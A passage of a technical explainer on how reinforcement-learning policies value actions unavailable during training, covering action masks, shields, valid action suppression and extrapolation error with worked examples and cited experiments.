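# How reinforcement-learning policies treat actions added after training

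## Policies, action sets and what it means to add an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) point out in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods assume a fixed set of actions. In practice, an agent may gain actions it could never take during training. For example, a robot gets a second gripper, a shop adds products to the catalogue behind its recommender, or an operator unlocks a command that was blocked throughout training. How the policy treats a new action depends on how engineers built the policy, and only sometimes on whether the action is any good.

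### The basic terms

A delivery robot is at the entrance of a building with a parcel for the floor above. The *state* is the robot's situation, such as its location and what it is carrying. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here taking the ramp or the stairs. A *reward* is a number the environment gives the robot after an action. This robot loses 1 point per minute and earns 10 on delivery. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now until the end of the task, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, though this example leaves discounting out. The ramp takes five minutes, so its return is 5. The stairs take seven minutes, so their return is 3.

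A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the *Q-function*, written $Q(s,a)$, as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A *greedy* agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Other policies do without a Q-function. A neural network computes a raw score for each action, the *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for the plainest version, with one adjustable number $\theta(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action:

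$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta(s,a'))}$$

With logits of 5 for the ramp and 3 for the stairs, the robot takes the ramp 88% of the time and the stairs 12%. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. *Policy gradient* methods train such a policy directly, by adjusting its parameters to make actions with better-than-usual results more probable.

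Two more tools matter when the list of actions can change. An *action mask* is a filter that sets the probability of disallowed actions to almost zero before the agent samples an action. An *action embedding* is a vector that represents an action. Similar actions, such as a ramp and a moving walkway, have vectors that are close together.

### Three ways for an action to be new

Suppose the building also has a lift that was out of service throughout training. The engineers gave the network an output for the lift but masked it. Mechanics now repair the lift, and the engineers remove the mask. The lift's output already had a logit during training, but the mask kept it from affecting behaviour. The policy has still received no information about the lift. The logit comes from the network's random starting weights and from how training on the ramp and the stairs changed the weights that all three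 outputs share.

A policy can instead take descriptions of its actions as input. Jain and colleagues built one that scores each action from the current state and a representation of how the action behaves, drawn from material such as videos of a tool in use. The same function scores every action, so actions can be added without changing the network. To score a new action, the policy relies on its description and on what training has taught the policy about such descriptions, which is easy to overestimate. Suppose each description lists travel time and steepness, and the stairs are both slower and steeper than the ramp. A policy trained on those two actions may have learned that slow is bad or that steep is bad. Both rules fit its training data, but they would score a fast, vertical lift differently.

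If nobody planned for the lift, the network has two outputs but now needs three. Some network designs don't allow outputs to be added. In *Breaking the Grid* (2026), a study of very large action sets, researchers changed the action spaces of trained maze agents without retraining, and the networks' design ruled out adding outputs. Where the design allows it, engineers add a new output unit, which needs initial weights. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose these weights at random, keep the old units' weights fixed at first, and then train further.

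Giving a new action random weights can change the policy sharply. The same problem arises in language models, whose output layer has the same form as the robot's, with one logit per word in the vocabulary followed by a softmax. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the vocabulary of GPT-2 small, a 125-million-parameter model, using the default small random weights. Given the opening "Dogs are great because they are", the model then generated only the new names. The near-zero weights gave these names logits near 0, while the old words all had large negative logits. The same could happen to the robot. Its policy is identical whether the logits of its existing actions are −95 and −97 or 5 and 3, but a new action with a logit of 0 would take practically all the probability in the first case and 0.6%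 in the second.

GPT-2 large did not have the problem. Hewitt's best guess is that the overall level of the logits is an accident of optimisation, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The remedy is to start the new word's vector at the average of all existing word vectors. Its logit is then the average of the old logits, and with $n$ old words its probability cannot exceed $1/(n+1)$. This average holds no more information about the particular word than zeros do, but it stops the new word from dominating the output. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2026) later added such information by deriving the new word's vector from the representations that the model already forms when it reads the word in its old, smaller pieces. The lift has no equivalent of those pieces to learn from.

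### Assigned value and true value

The *assigned value* of an action is the score, estimated return or probability that the trained policy gives it. The *true value* is the return that taking the action would actually produce. For example, two buildings might look identical to the robot. In one, the lift reaches the upper floor in two minutes, and its true value is 8. In the other, the lift goes only to the basement, the detour takes twelve minutes in all, and its true value is −2. If the policy's output for the lift has always been masked, the policy assigns the lift the same value in both buildings, because nothing in its training or input differs between them.

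Most papers report the return the policy earned with the new actions available, rather than either of these quantities. Jain and colleagues train and test for expected return. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement. They warn that a random policy is likely to show a gap of zero.

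For someone who wants parcels delivered, return is the right thing to measure. It is a poor guide to how the policy treats the new action, because in a one-step choice the expected return is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\, q(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is the true value, and the sum does not reveal its parts. A robot that takes a lift worth 8 half the time, and the ramp otherwise, averages 6.5. So does a robot that always takes a lift worth 6.5. If the lift happens to be worth 5, the same as the ramp, the average is 5 however often the robot rides it. A high return may mean that the policy ranked the new action well, or that the new action was so good that even a careless ranking paid off.

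To distinguish an action's assigned value from its true value, experimenters need to measure both. They can read the assigned value from the network as soon as the action becomes available, before the agent has tried it. To estimate the true value, they can force the action, let the policy continue from there and average the returns over many runs, which is the Monte Carlo method that Murphy describes for estimating Q-values. A Q-value can be checked against the true value because it is in units of return, but a logit has no such units, and only its rank among the other logits, or the resulting probability, can be used to predict behaviour.

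### A table with one untouched entry

The simplest learner keeps its Q-function as a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the Q-learning algorithm changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The update moves the entry part of the way from its old value towards the reward plus the discounted highest value in the next state. All other entries stay the same.

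After enough deliveries, the robot's table holds 5 for the ramp and 3 for the stairs. The lift was never available, so its entry still holds the initial value the programmer chose. If every entry started at 0, the lift's entry is still 0 when the lift opens, and a greedy robot ignores it. If every entry started at 10, experience has lowered the ramp and stairs to 5 and 3 while the lift is still at 10, so the robot takes it at once. A softmax policy changes this only a little. With the table entries as logits, it chooses the lift 0.6% of the time if the lift's entry is 0 and 99.2% of the time if it is 10.

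Programmers sometimes choose high starting values to make an agent try every action. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, note that some actions can then look good for a long time without real evidence. During ordinary learning, trials eventually correct these overestimates. A locked action gets no trials, so it keeps its starting value until someone unlocks it.

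Murphy works through a small example in which trying an action corrects its value. An agent moves up or down a line of cells, with a reward of 1 at the bottom end and a discount factor of 0.9. After two rounds, the table has the correct value of 1 for moving down from the third cell, but the value for moving up from that cell is still 0, its starting value, because the agent has not tried it. The agent tries it in the third round, and the value rises to 0.81, which is the true value under the best policy. If a mask had blocked that move, the value would have stayed at 0. The proof that Q-learning finds the correct values requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, which it cannot do for a locked action.

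A locked entry can do harm even before it opens, because the update uses the maximum value in the next state. If that maximum includes locked entries, an untouched value of 10 for the lift inflates the value of every action that leads to the entrance. The mask therefore has to apply to the maximum as well as to the choice of action.

### Why a network differs from a table

A neural network computes its action values through shared internal layers, so an update meant for one action also shifts the values of others, including actions the agent has never taken.

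The effect is easy to compute in the design that Wang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which splits the Q-function into a part common to all actions in a state and a separate part for each action. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) shows that the common part equals the mean Q-value over all the actions, because the network centres the separate parts so that they sum to zero. That mean includes masked actions.

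The robot's single decision can be written in this form, with the common part and the three action scores before centring as the only parameters. If small gradient steps train the ramp's value to 5 and the stairs' value to 3, the lift's value ends at about 2.3 when all three values start at 0, and at about 6.6 when they start at 10. For a starting value $c$, the lift ends at $(16 + 3c)/7$, so three sevenths of the starting value remains and the rest comes from training the ramp and the stairs. The lift ranks highest only if the starting value exceeds about 6.3, whereas in the table any start above 5 is enough. The robot has learned nothing about the lift, but training on the other two actions has changed the lift's value by an amount that depends on the architecture.

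Wang and colleagues write that in ordinary networks, unlike in their design, an update to one action's value leaves the values of all other actions unchanged. This is true only of the last layer of weights, because every output uses the layers beneath it. They also report that on the Atari game Seaquest, a trained agent's best and second-best actions differed in value by about 0.04 on average, while the value of a typical state was about 15. With gaps this small, a slight change in values can reorder the policy's preferences, and an action whose value has drifted close to the average for the state could rank near the top or the bottom.

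In larger networks, the sum is too long to do by hand. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set ten networks to output a high starting value and trained them all on the same few data points. The networks' outputs differed dramatically away from those points. The researchers concluded that one cannot predict whether a network will overestimate or underestimate untried actions, and that a high starting value does not reliably stay high. They instead add a bonus of $C/(N+1)^M$ to each Q-value, where $N$ counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state and the designer picks $C$ and $M$. With $C = 10$ and $M = 1$, an untried lift gets a bonus of 10 points and a ramp taken 99 times gets 0.1. The lift's high value then comes from the designer's choice of $C$ and is still not evidence about the lift.

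### The formal setting

Researchers define the problem with two action sets that share no actions, $A$ for training and $A'$ for testing. In the version of Jain and colleagues, the agent gets no further training. Each test episode offers a selection $\mathcal{A}$ of actions from $A'$, and the aim is a policy $\pi(a|s,\mathcal{A})$ that takes this selection as an input and earns the highest expected return across such selections. This is *zero-shot generalization* to new actions, which the term does not usually cover in the field. The framework in the survey by Kirk and colleagues lets the rewards, dynamics and observations change between training and test but holds the action space fixed.

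Pan and colleagues define a version of this problem with retraining. The agent learns a series of tasks in turn, all with the same states but with different action sets. From one task to the next, the set may gain actions, lose some, do both, or change completely. An action that appears in two tasks has the same effects and rewards in both. The objective is the average return over all tasks so far, so forgetting earlier tasks while learning a new one lowers the agent's result.

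When the test set $A'$ is disjoint from $A$, every available action is new, so the results show how well the policy ranks new actions against each other. Testing whether it would favour the lift over the ramp it has used many times requires keeping the old actions available.

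## Removing the mask from a policy trained with one

Removing an action mask makes an action available alongside the old ones. The policy's behaviour then depends on the logit that action already had while masked. In a table, the entry for a masked action, such as taking a locked lift, keeps its starting value. Whether a masked logit also stays unchanged depends on how the mask affects training as well as behaviour.

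### What the mask does to the gradient

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a very small case. A policy chooses once among four actions, every action earns a reward of 1, and the four logits are themselves the adjustable parameters. All four start at 1.0, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the policy samples the first action. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the logits, is then

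$$[0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25].$$

The sampled action's logit rises in proportion to one minus that action's probability, and each other action's logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

Now block the third action. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The other three actions get a probability of 0.33 each, and the same sample produces the gradient

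$$[0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33].$$

The third entry is zero because the mask replaced the logit with a constant before the softmax, so changing the logit would not have changed the action probabilities. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In that state, the mask therefore stops the agent from choosing the action and also keeps any gradient from passing through the action's logit.

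Suppose training ends with logits of 4, 0 and −1 for the permitted actions, while the blocked action's logit is still at 1. With the mask on, the policy takes the first action 97.6% of the time. When the mask comes off, the previously blocked action, which the policy has never tried, gets 4.6%. That is more than the actions with logits 0 and −1, which get 1.7% and 0.6% and which the policy tried during training and learned to take less often.

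The same result holds for other numbers. The masked gradient's entries for the permitted actions add up to zero, so plain gradient ascent never changes the average of their logits. If all the logits start equal, the blocked logit always ends up exactly at the average of the permitted ones. Hewitt's remedy deliberately puts a new word at that same average, so the same ceiling applies, and with three permitted actions the blocked one can never get more than 25%. It will also outrank at least one permitted action, unless the permitted actions all tie. Its share shrinks as the policy favours one action more strongly. At logits of 10, −3 and −4 it would get about 0.01%, although training has still provided no evidence about it.

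Small differences in the code can undo this. Huang and Ontañón also tested what they call naive masking, which samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example, the blocked logit then gets a gradient of −0.25 instead of 0. It falls because another action earned a positive return, and it would rise if that return were negative. Predicting how a policy will treat an unlocked action therefore requires knowing which version its engineers used.

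### How a blocked logit can still move

In a neural network, the logits are outputs rather than parameters. A common last layer computes each logit by multiplying the network's internal features of the state by a set of weights belonging to that action:

$$z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$$

If the mask blocks an action in every state, the policy gradient for that action's weights $w_a$ is zero. The features $\phi(s)$ still change during training, because the logits of the permitted actions also depend on them.

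If the delivery robot has two features at the entrance, both equal to 1, and the lift's random starting weights are 2 and −1, the lift's logit is 1. If training on the permitted actions doubles the first feature, the lift's logit becomes 3. If training instead multiplies the second feature by four, it becomes −2. With permitted logits of 4, 0 and −1 in both cases, the unlocked lift has a probability of 26% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, because training changed the features differently while the lift's weights stayed the same.

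Most masks in practice block an action in some states and permit it in others, so the action's own weights are trained wherever it is allowed, and the effects carry over to states where it is blocked. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. The action "descend" works only on a ladder leading down, and only after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Agents trained with a mask learned to choose it there. In states where it was impossible, the policy still gave it a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 before the mask was applied. "Descend" isn't strictly a new action for these agents, because they have tried it on ladders, but the measurement shows how much shared weights can change a blocked action's logit.

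### Taking the mask away in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from trained agents. They trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, on four map sizes in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agents had 200 steps to harvest resources and carry them to the base, and they earned 1 point for each harvest and 1 point for each delivery.

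An order in this game has eight parts, including the location of the acting unit, the type of action and its direction. The mask covered only the acting unit and the target of an attack. Usually only two units could act, the base and one worker, so the mask blocked 14 of 16 locations on the smallest map and 574 of 576 on the largest.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Orders to invalid locations per game, without it |
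|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents kept 84% of their return on the smallest map and 43% on the largest. The softmax explains part of the decline. Suppose the worker's location has a logit of 3 and all other locations have 0. With the mask on, only the worker's and the base's locations are available, so the worker's location has a probability of 95% on any map. Without the mask, that probability is 57% on the 4×4 map and 3% on the 24×24 map, where hundreds of small probabilities add up. Masked training does little to raise the worker's logit further, since the blocked locations don't reduce the return.

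The real agents did better than that. On the largest map, they sent about a quarter of their orders to a valid unit, compared with one in 288 for a uniformly random choice. Their logits therefore favoured the right places, either because training had greatly raised the logits of useful locations or because shared weights had lowered the others. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the returns. Huang and Ontañón also used different network architectures for different maps, so map size was not the only thing that changed.

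Other agents trained without a mask and, in most versions, were penalized for invalid orders. On the three larger maps, none of them averaged more than 1 point, far below the agents whose mask was removed after training. On the 4×4 map, those trained with a penalty of 0.01 reached the full 40 points, compared with 33.5 for the agents whose mask was removed.

The test removed only a partial mask, so it probably understates the damage to a system that relies on a full one. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) later trained agents for the whole game, including combat. Masking invalid action types but not invalid parameters had little effect on the agents' win rate, while masking both improved it considerably. The more a mask contributes to good play during training, the less the policy needs to learn for itself.

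### Blocked actions and useless actions

Instead of masking the broken lift, the engineers could have let the robot press the button, wait a minute for nothing and lose a point. The robot never rides the lift in training either way, but the resulting policies are very different, because only a robot that can press the button gets evidence about what pressing it does.

An agent trained without a mask keeps trying an action in states where it does nothing, and training lowers the action's logit. The same weights also affect the logit in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where the action would work. For example, "descend" may have almost no probability left by the time the agent reaches the ladder. Zabounidis and colleagues call this effect *valid action suppression*.

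Their theorem gives the size of the effect for a policy with the linear last layer described above and fixed features. Let $a$ be the action, $s^*$ a state where it works but which the agent has not visited, and $n$ the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. The theorem needs two conditions:

- In every state the agent visits, $a$ is worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that their product with a weighted average of the visited features is positive.

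At a visited state, the expected push on the logit of $a$ is $\pi(a|s)A(s,a)$. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the policy's average, and it is negative for a useless action. The push changes the weights $w_a$, and through them it lowers the logit at $s^*$ by

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a|s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the average runs over visited states. Adding these drops over $T$ training steps gives $K_T$. The changes to all $n$ logits sum to zero, so the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting level, and the probability of the action obeys

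$$\pi_T(a|s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions, a $K_T$ of 5.5 caps the probability at just under 0.0001.

The bound is exponential in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. The two differ because each drop contains the factor $\pi(a|s)$, so the drops get smaller as the action becomes rarer in the visited states. With plain gradient steps and a constant disadvantage, the probability eventually falls roughly as one over the number of steps.

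Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping probabilities spread out. The theorem shows that with such a bonus, the suppressed action's probability has a lower bound of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor. For the largest network in the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.002 and $\gamma$ was 0.999. Even with a maximum reward of 1, the bound is $e^{-500{,}000}$, which is too small to matter in practice.

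In Craftax, the probability of choosing "descend" in states where it works fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Invalid moves in Craftax waste a step but carry no other penalty, and the wasted step was enough to cause this drop. In a corridor game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

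If an action stays available during training, its probability can recover. Once an agent happens to use "descend" on a ladder often enough, training makes the action more likely again. After a billion frames, the unmasked agents with the largest network scored 43.9, close to the masked agents' 45.6. If training stops before the robot's lift is repaired, the lift's probability can't recover this way. A policy that gives the lift a probability of 4.6%, as the untouched logit did in the example, takes it about once in 22 deliveries. At 0.01%, the robot takes it once in 10,000, even though the repaired lift has the same true value in both cases.

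Unmasked training made "descend" too unlikely on ladders, where it was useful, while masked training left it far too likely everywhere else. To predict what a policy will do with an unlocked action, one has to know whether the agent could try it in training, not just that it never worked there.

### Replacing the mask with a learned one

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the overrating of "descend" to the network's features. They found that, under masked training, the features in states where an action works had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with those in states where it doesn't. The mask already separates these states perfectly, so training does not reward the network for telling them apart.

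Their remedy adds a small classifier for each action that predicts from the shared features whether the action is valid. During training, the agents still use the true mask, and the classifiers learn from its labels. Errors count for more when they would change the policy's behaviour more. This brought the correlation down to about 0.4, although for "descend" it was still 0.65 to 0.7 in the first 200 million frames. After training, the classifiers' predictions can replace the mask.

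With the largest of the three network designs, agents trained with only a mask scored 45.6 on Craftax with the true mask and −0.9 without it. Agents trained with both the mask and the classifiers scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe that last figure as the result of removing the mask, but their results list it under the heading for predicted masks, and these agents had no trained classifier to predict one. In an appendix, they attribute the collapse to the missing classifier. If an untrained predictor was filtering the agents' moves, it could have blocked good ones, so the score would be weak evidence about the underlying policy. But the agents trained without any mask had no classifier either, and their scores are identical under both headings, which suggests that no filter was applied when the classifier was missing.

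The score fits both readings. In Craftax, achievements earn at least 1 point and each lost point of health subtracts 0.1, so an agent scores −0.9 if it achieves nothing and loses nine points of health. A bad filter could cause that, and so could a policy with no filter that keeps attempting valuable but impossible actions until it dies, which is plausible given the probabilities measured for "descend". The −0.9 therefore can't be used to measure how much removing a mask lowers performance, though the μRTS returns can, since those agents clearly ran with no mask on the parts of the order that it had covered.

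The learned mask solves the problem of a filter that is missing after training, but it would not help with an action that was locked throughout training. If a lift was out of service in every training state, the classifier was trained only on the label "invalid" for it. The classifier would probably keep blocking the lift after the repair, even if the policy gave the lift a high logit.

### Masks that cover attractive actions

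In μRTS and Craftax, the masks covered moves that do nothing, so removing them only gives the agent new ways to waste a step. The return can't rise, and how far it falls reflects how often the policy picks one of these moves. These experiments show that policies do take actions they were never allowed to take in training, but not how a policy would rank a newly allowed action that is useful.

Some masks block moves that would work. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to impose rules of thumb, such as forbidding a manager's software from ordering more than twice the last period's demand. Larger orders remain possible and may occasionally be better, and they warn that a mask that is too strict can lead to worse policies. Safety research had already used masks called *shields*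 to block moves that are possible but too dangerous, although Stappert, Lutz and colleagues write that earlier masks served only to exclude invalid actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that applies a shield at every training step.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared how agents played with a shield switched on and off. The game was a two-player version of Snake in which a player could win by cutting off the rival, which earned 100 points but required getting dangerously close. The agents learned Q-values with a neural network, and the strict version of the shield blocked any corridor with more than a 1% risk of a collision. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

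| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 919 | 776 |
| Looser shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. When it was removed, the agent trained behind the strict shield won 208 fewer times, while the one trained without a shield won 43 fewer times. The penalties lowered the Q-values of blocked moves without the agent having to try them, but they made up only part of the loss. The most likely explanation is that the shielded agents rated risky corridors too highly because they had never crashed in one. This test is closer to offering a policy an attractive option than to ordering it to an empty square, but the attractive moves here were bad. A policy that rated every unfamiliar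 move highly would therefore fail this test but pass one in which the unfamiliar move was good.

The effect of removing a shield also depends on whether training continues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), policy gradient agents trained in six small worlds where they could observe only part of their surroundings. Some lost their shield after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes and kept learning. After training, agents averaged 502 safety violations if their shield had been switched off suddenly, 5 if it had been phased out gradually and 1,023 if they had never had one. Losing a shield partway through training was therefore better than never having one, the reverse of the Snake result. The agents had thousands of episodes to correct their mistakes, and without a shield many had trouble learning the task at all. The figures reflect what the agents had learned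 by the end of training, not how they valued the blocked moves when the shield went off.

In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (October 2026), Mu, Shen and Shu trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to carry out small tasks on web pages, one action at a time. They then offered it batched clicks, which perform two clicks in a single decision. The new actions slightly raised the best return that any policy could achieve, but the trained model's success rate fell when it got them without further training. After more training with the batched clicks, it did better than both the original model and a copy that had received the same amount of extra training without them.

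This is the most direct evidence so far that a policy can do worse when it gains a good action, but the setup differs from lifting a mask. Unmasking an output leaves the old logits unchanged, along with the odds between any two old actions. Mu and colleagues' model reads its list of actions in the prompt, so a longer list changes the input and can change every logit. The same study shows that the model is sensitive to such changes, since shifting the codes that stood for the actions, without changing the actions themselves, cut its success rate from 85.0% to 57.1%. Some of the loss with batched clicks may therefore come from the model choosing worse among the old actions, and the success rate alone does not show how it ranked the new ones.

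## How value estimates extend to actions never tried

If a mask blocked an action throughout training, or the action is missing from the training data, a Q-function has to estimate its value without any examples. This problem arises constantly in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment. For example, a hospital's records contain only the treatments its doctors chose. Most of what researchers know about the values assigned to untried actions therefore comes from offline learning.

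In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) use the term *extrapolation error* for an unrealistic value estimate of a state-action pair that is missing from the data. They trace it partly to datasets that misrepresent the odds of random outcomes, and partly to training that gives most weight to common pairs, which may not be the ones the new policy chooses. When an action has no data at all, nothing nearby constrains its estimate, so the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

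They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent trained in the usual way, while a second learned from exactly the same experience the first gathered. Both used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network learns Q-values and another learns to pick the action with the highest Q-value. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the new data corrected the estimate, but the second agent's overestimates were never corrected this way. Another agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It quickly switched to actions the expert had not taken, because its network overrated them, and it failed to learn the task.

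Fujimoto and colleagues show that when Q-values are stored in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, every untried action ends the task at once and gives a reward equal to its starting Q-value. If the entry for the delivery robot's lift starts at 10, the robot learns to act as if taking the lift gave a reward of 10.

### How the maximum spreads an overestimate

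Suppose the robot learns from the records of earlier robots, which used the ramp, worth 5, and the stairs, worth 3. The entrance also has a lift, a hoist, a side passage and a fire escape, which no earlier robot tried. Each is really worth 2, but the network estimates their values as 6, −2, 3 and 1. Although the errors (+4, −4, +1 and −1) average zero, the Q-learning target takes the highest value at the entrance, which is the lift's overestimate of 6.

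One step earlier, in the courtyard, the robot can walk to the entrance, which loses 2 points, or hand the parcel to a porter, which is worth 3.5. Walking is really worth −2 + 5 = 3 if the robot then takes the ramp, so the porter is the better choice. But the target for walking uses the lift's estimated value of 6, which gives −2 + 6 = 4, so the robot walks, takes the lift and ends up with 0. The error in the value of the lift, which nobody had tried, has reversed a choice between two actions that both appear often in the records. If the lift's error had been −4 instead, the maximum would have been the ramp's 5, and the robot would have chosen the porter.

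The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two stages: the maximum selects an optimistic error, and *bootstrapping*, the use of estimates as training targets for other estimates, passes it backwards. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound how it accumulates. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after round $k$ of training and $\delta_k$ the error newly made in that round, then

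$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')].$$

If the new error $\delta_k$ is 1 in every round and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound allows the total error to reach 100. Training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only for the state-action pairs in the data. An agent given more and more expert data on a simulated running robot continued to earn negative returns, while its estimated values were enormous.

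As with a table of values, masking a locked action when taking the maximum prevents this spread. But the lift's own value is still extrapolated, and it starts to affect behaviour on the day the lift opens.

Agents that continue to act usually correct such errors, but the errors can do damage first. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave online agents long vectors computed from the state and action as extra inputs. On a simulated four-legged robot, the estimated values sometimes jumped, and the returns dipped at the same time. The size of the action-dependent inputs affected how unstable the estimates were. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore limited the next state's value in each target to the range of values the network gives to state-action pairs in the data. An untried action can still get a wild estimate, but the limit keeps the full error out of the targets.

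### What determines the extrapolated value

When training changes a network's output for one input, the outputs for other inputs change too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how strongly two inputs are linked:

$$k(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x') \rangle$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are pairs of state and action, $f_\theta$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its weights. Each gradient lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and the kernel is the product of the two lists. A small training step of size $\eta$ that corrects an error $e$ at $x$ changes the output at $x'$ by about $\eta\, e\, k(x,x')$. The value of an untried action after training is therefore roughly its starting value plus the sum of all these side effects:

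$$f_T(x') \approx f_0(x') + \eta \sum_t e_t\, k_t(x_t, x')$$

In a table, the kernel between two different entries is zero, so the lift keeps its starting value. In the dueling design, an action's kernel is 5/3 with itself and 2/3 with any other action in the same state. The ratio of 2/3 to 5/3 is 0.4, so each point that a step adds directly to the ramp's value adds 0.4 to the lift's. These additions brought the lift's value to 2.3 in the earlier example. The suppression of "descend" in Craftax was the same kind of side effect with a negative sign.

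The kernel can grow as two points get further apart. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found this in a plain two-layer network with two inputs. Raising the output slightly at (0.1, 0.2) raised it about 4.5 times as much at (4, 4).

This can make training raise its own target. Suppose a recorded step has a reward of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. A Q-function with a single positive weight $w$ assigns $w$ to the recorded action and $2w$ to an untried action in the next state. The correct values are all 0, but the target is 0.9 × 2$w$ = 1.8$w$, so training raises $w$. The target then rises 1.8 times as fast as the estimate, and the gap widens with every update. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. For a single recorded step $x$ and the next-state action $x^*$ with the highest estimated value, it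 happens when $\gamma\, k(x^*,x)$ is greater than $k(x,x)$.

In one run, the researchers fitted a straight line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500. From this they predicted that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network broke down at that point. They based the prediction only on the course of training, without using the true value of any untried action.

The kernel is large at a distance because of the shape of the network's units. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Along any straight line, far enough from the data, each unit either stays at zero or grows linearly, so the whole network is linear there. Suppose the robot can choose its speed, and the recorded speeds range from 0.2, with a value of 2, to 0.6, with a value of 4. A network that continues this line estimates a value of 6 at full speed,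 1.0. If the robot drops the parcel at any speed above 0.7, the true value could be −5.

Extending a value estimate in a straight line can also make it too low. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Continuing the slope at the edge gives about 27 at $x = 6$, where the correct value is 36. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, also grew linearly in both directions, while one of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The policy's optimism comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate, not from linear continuation itself, because a line that rises in any direction has its maximum at the edge of the permitted range.

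This account applies to networks that take the action as an input, for example as a speed or a description. If the lift has its own output instead, the network has no trend across actions to extend, and the lift's estimated value depends on that output's starting weights and on the shared layers.

### Inside and outside the range of the data

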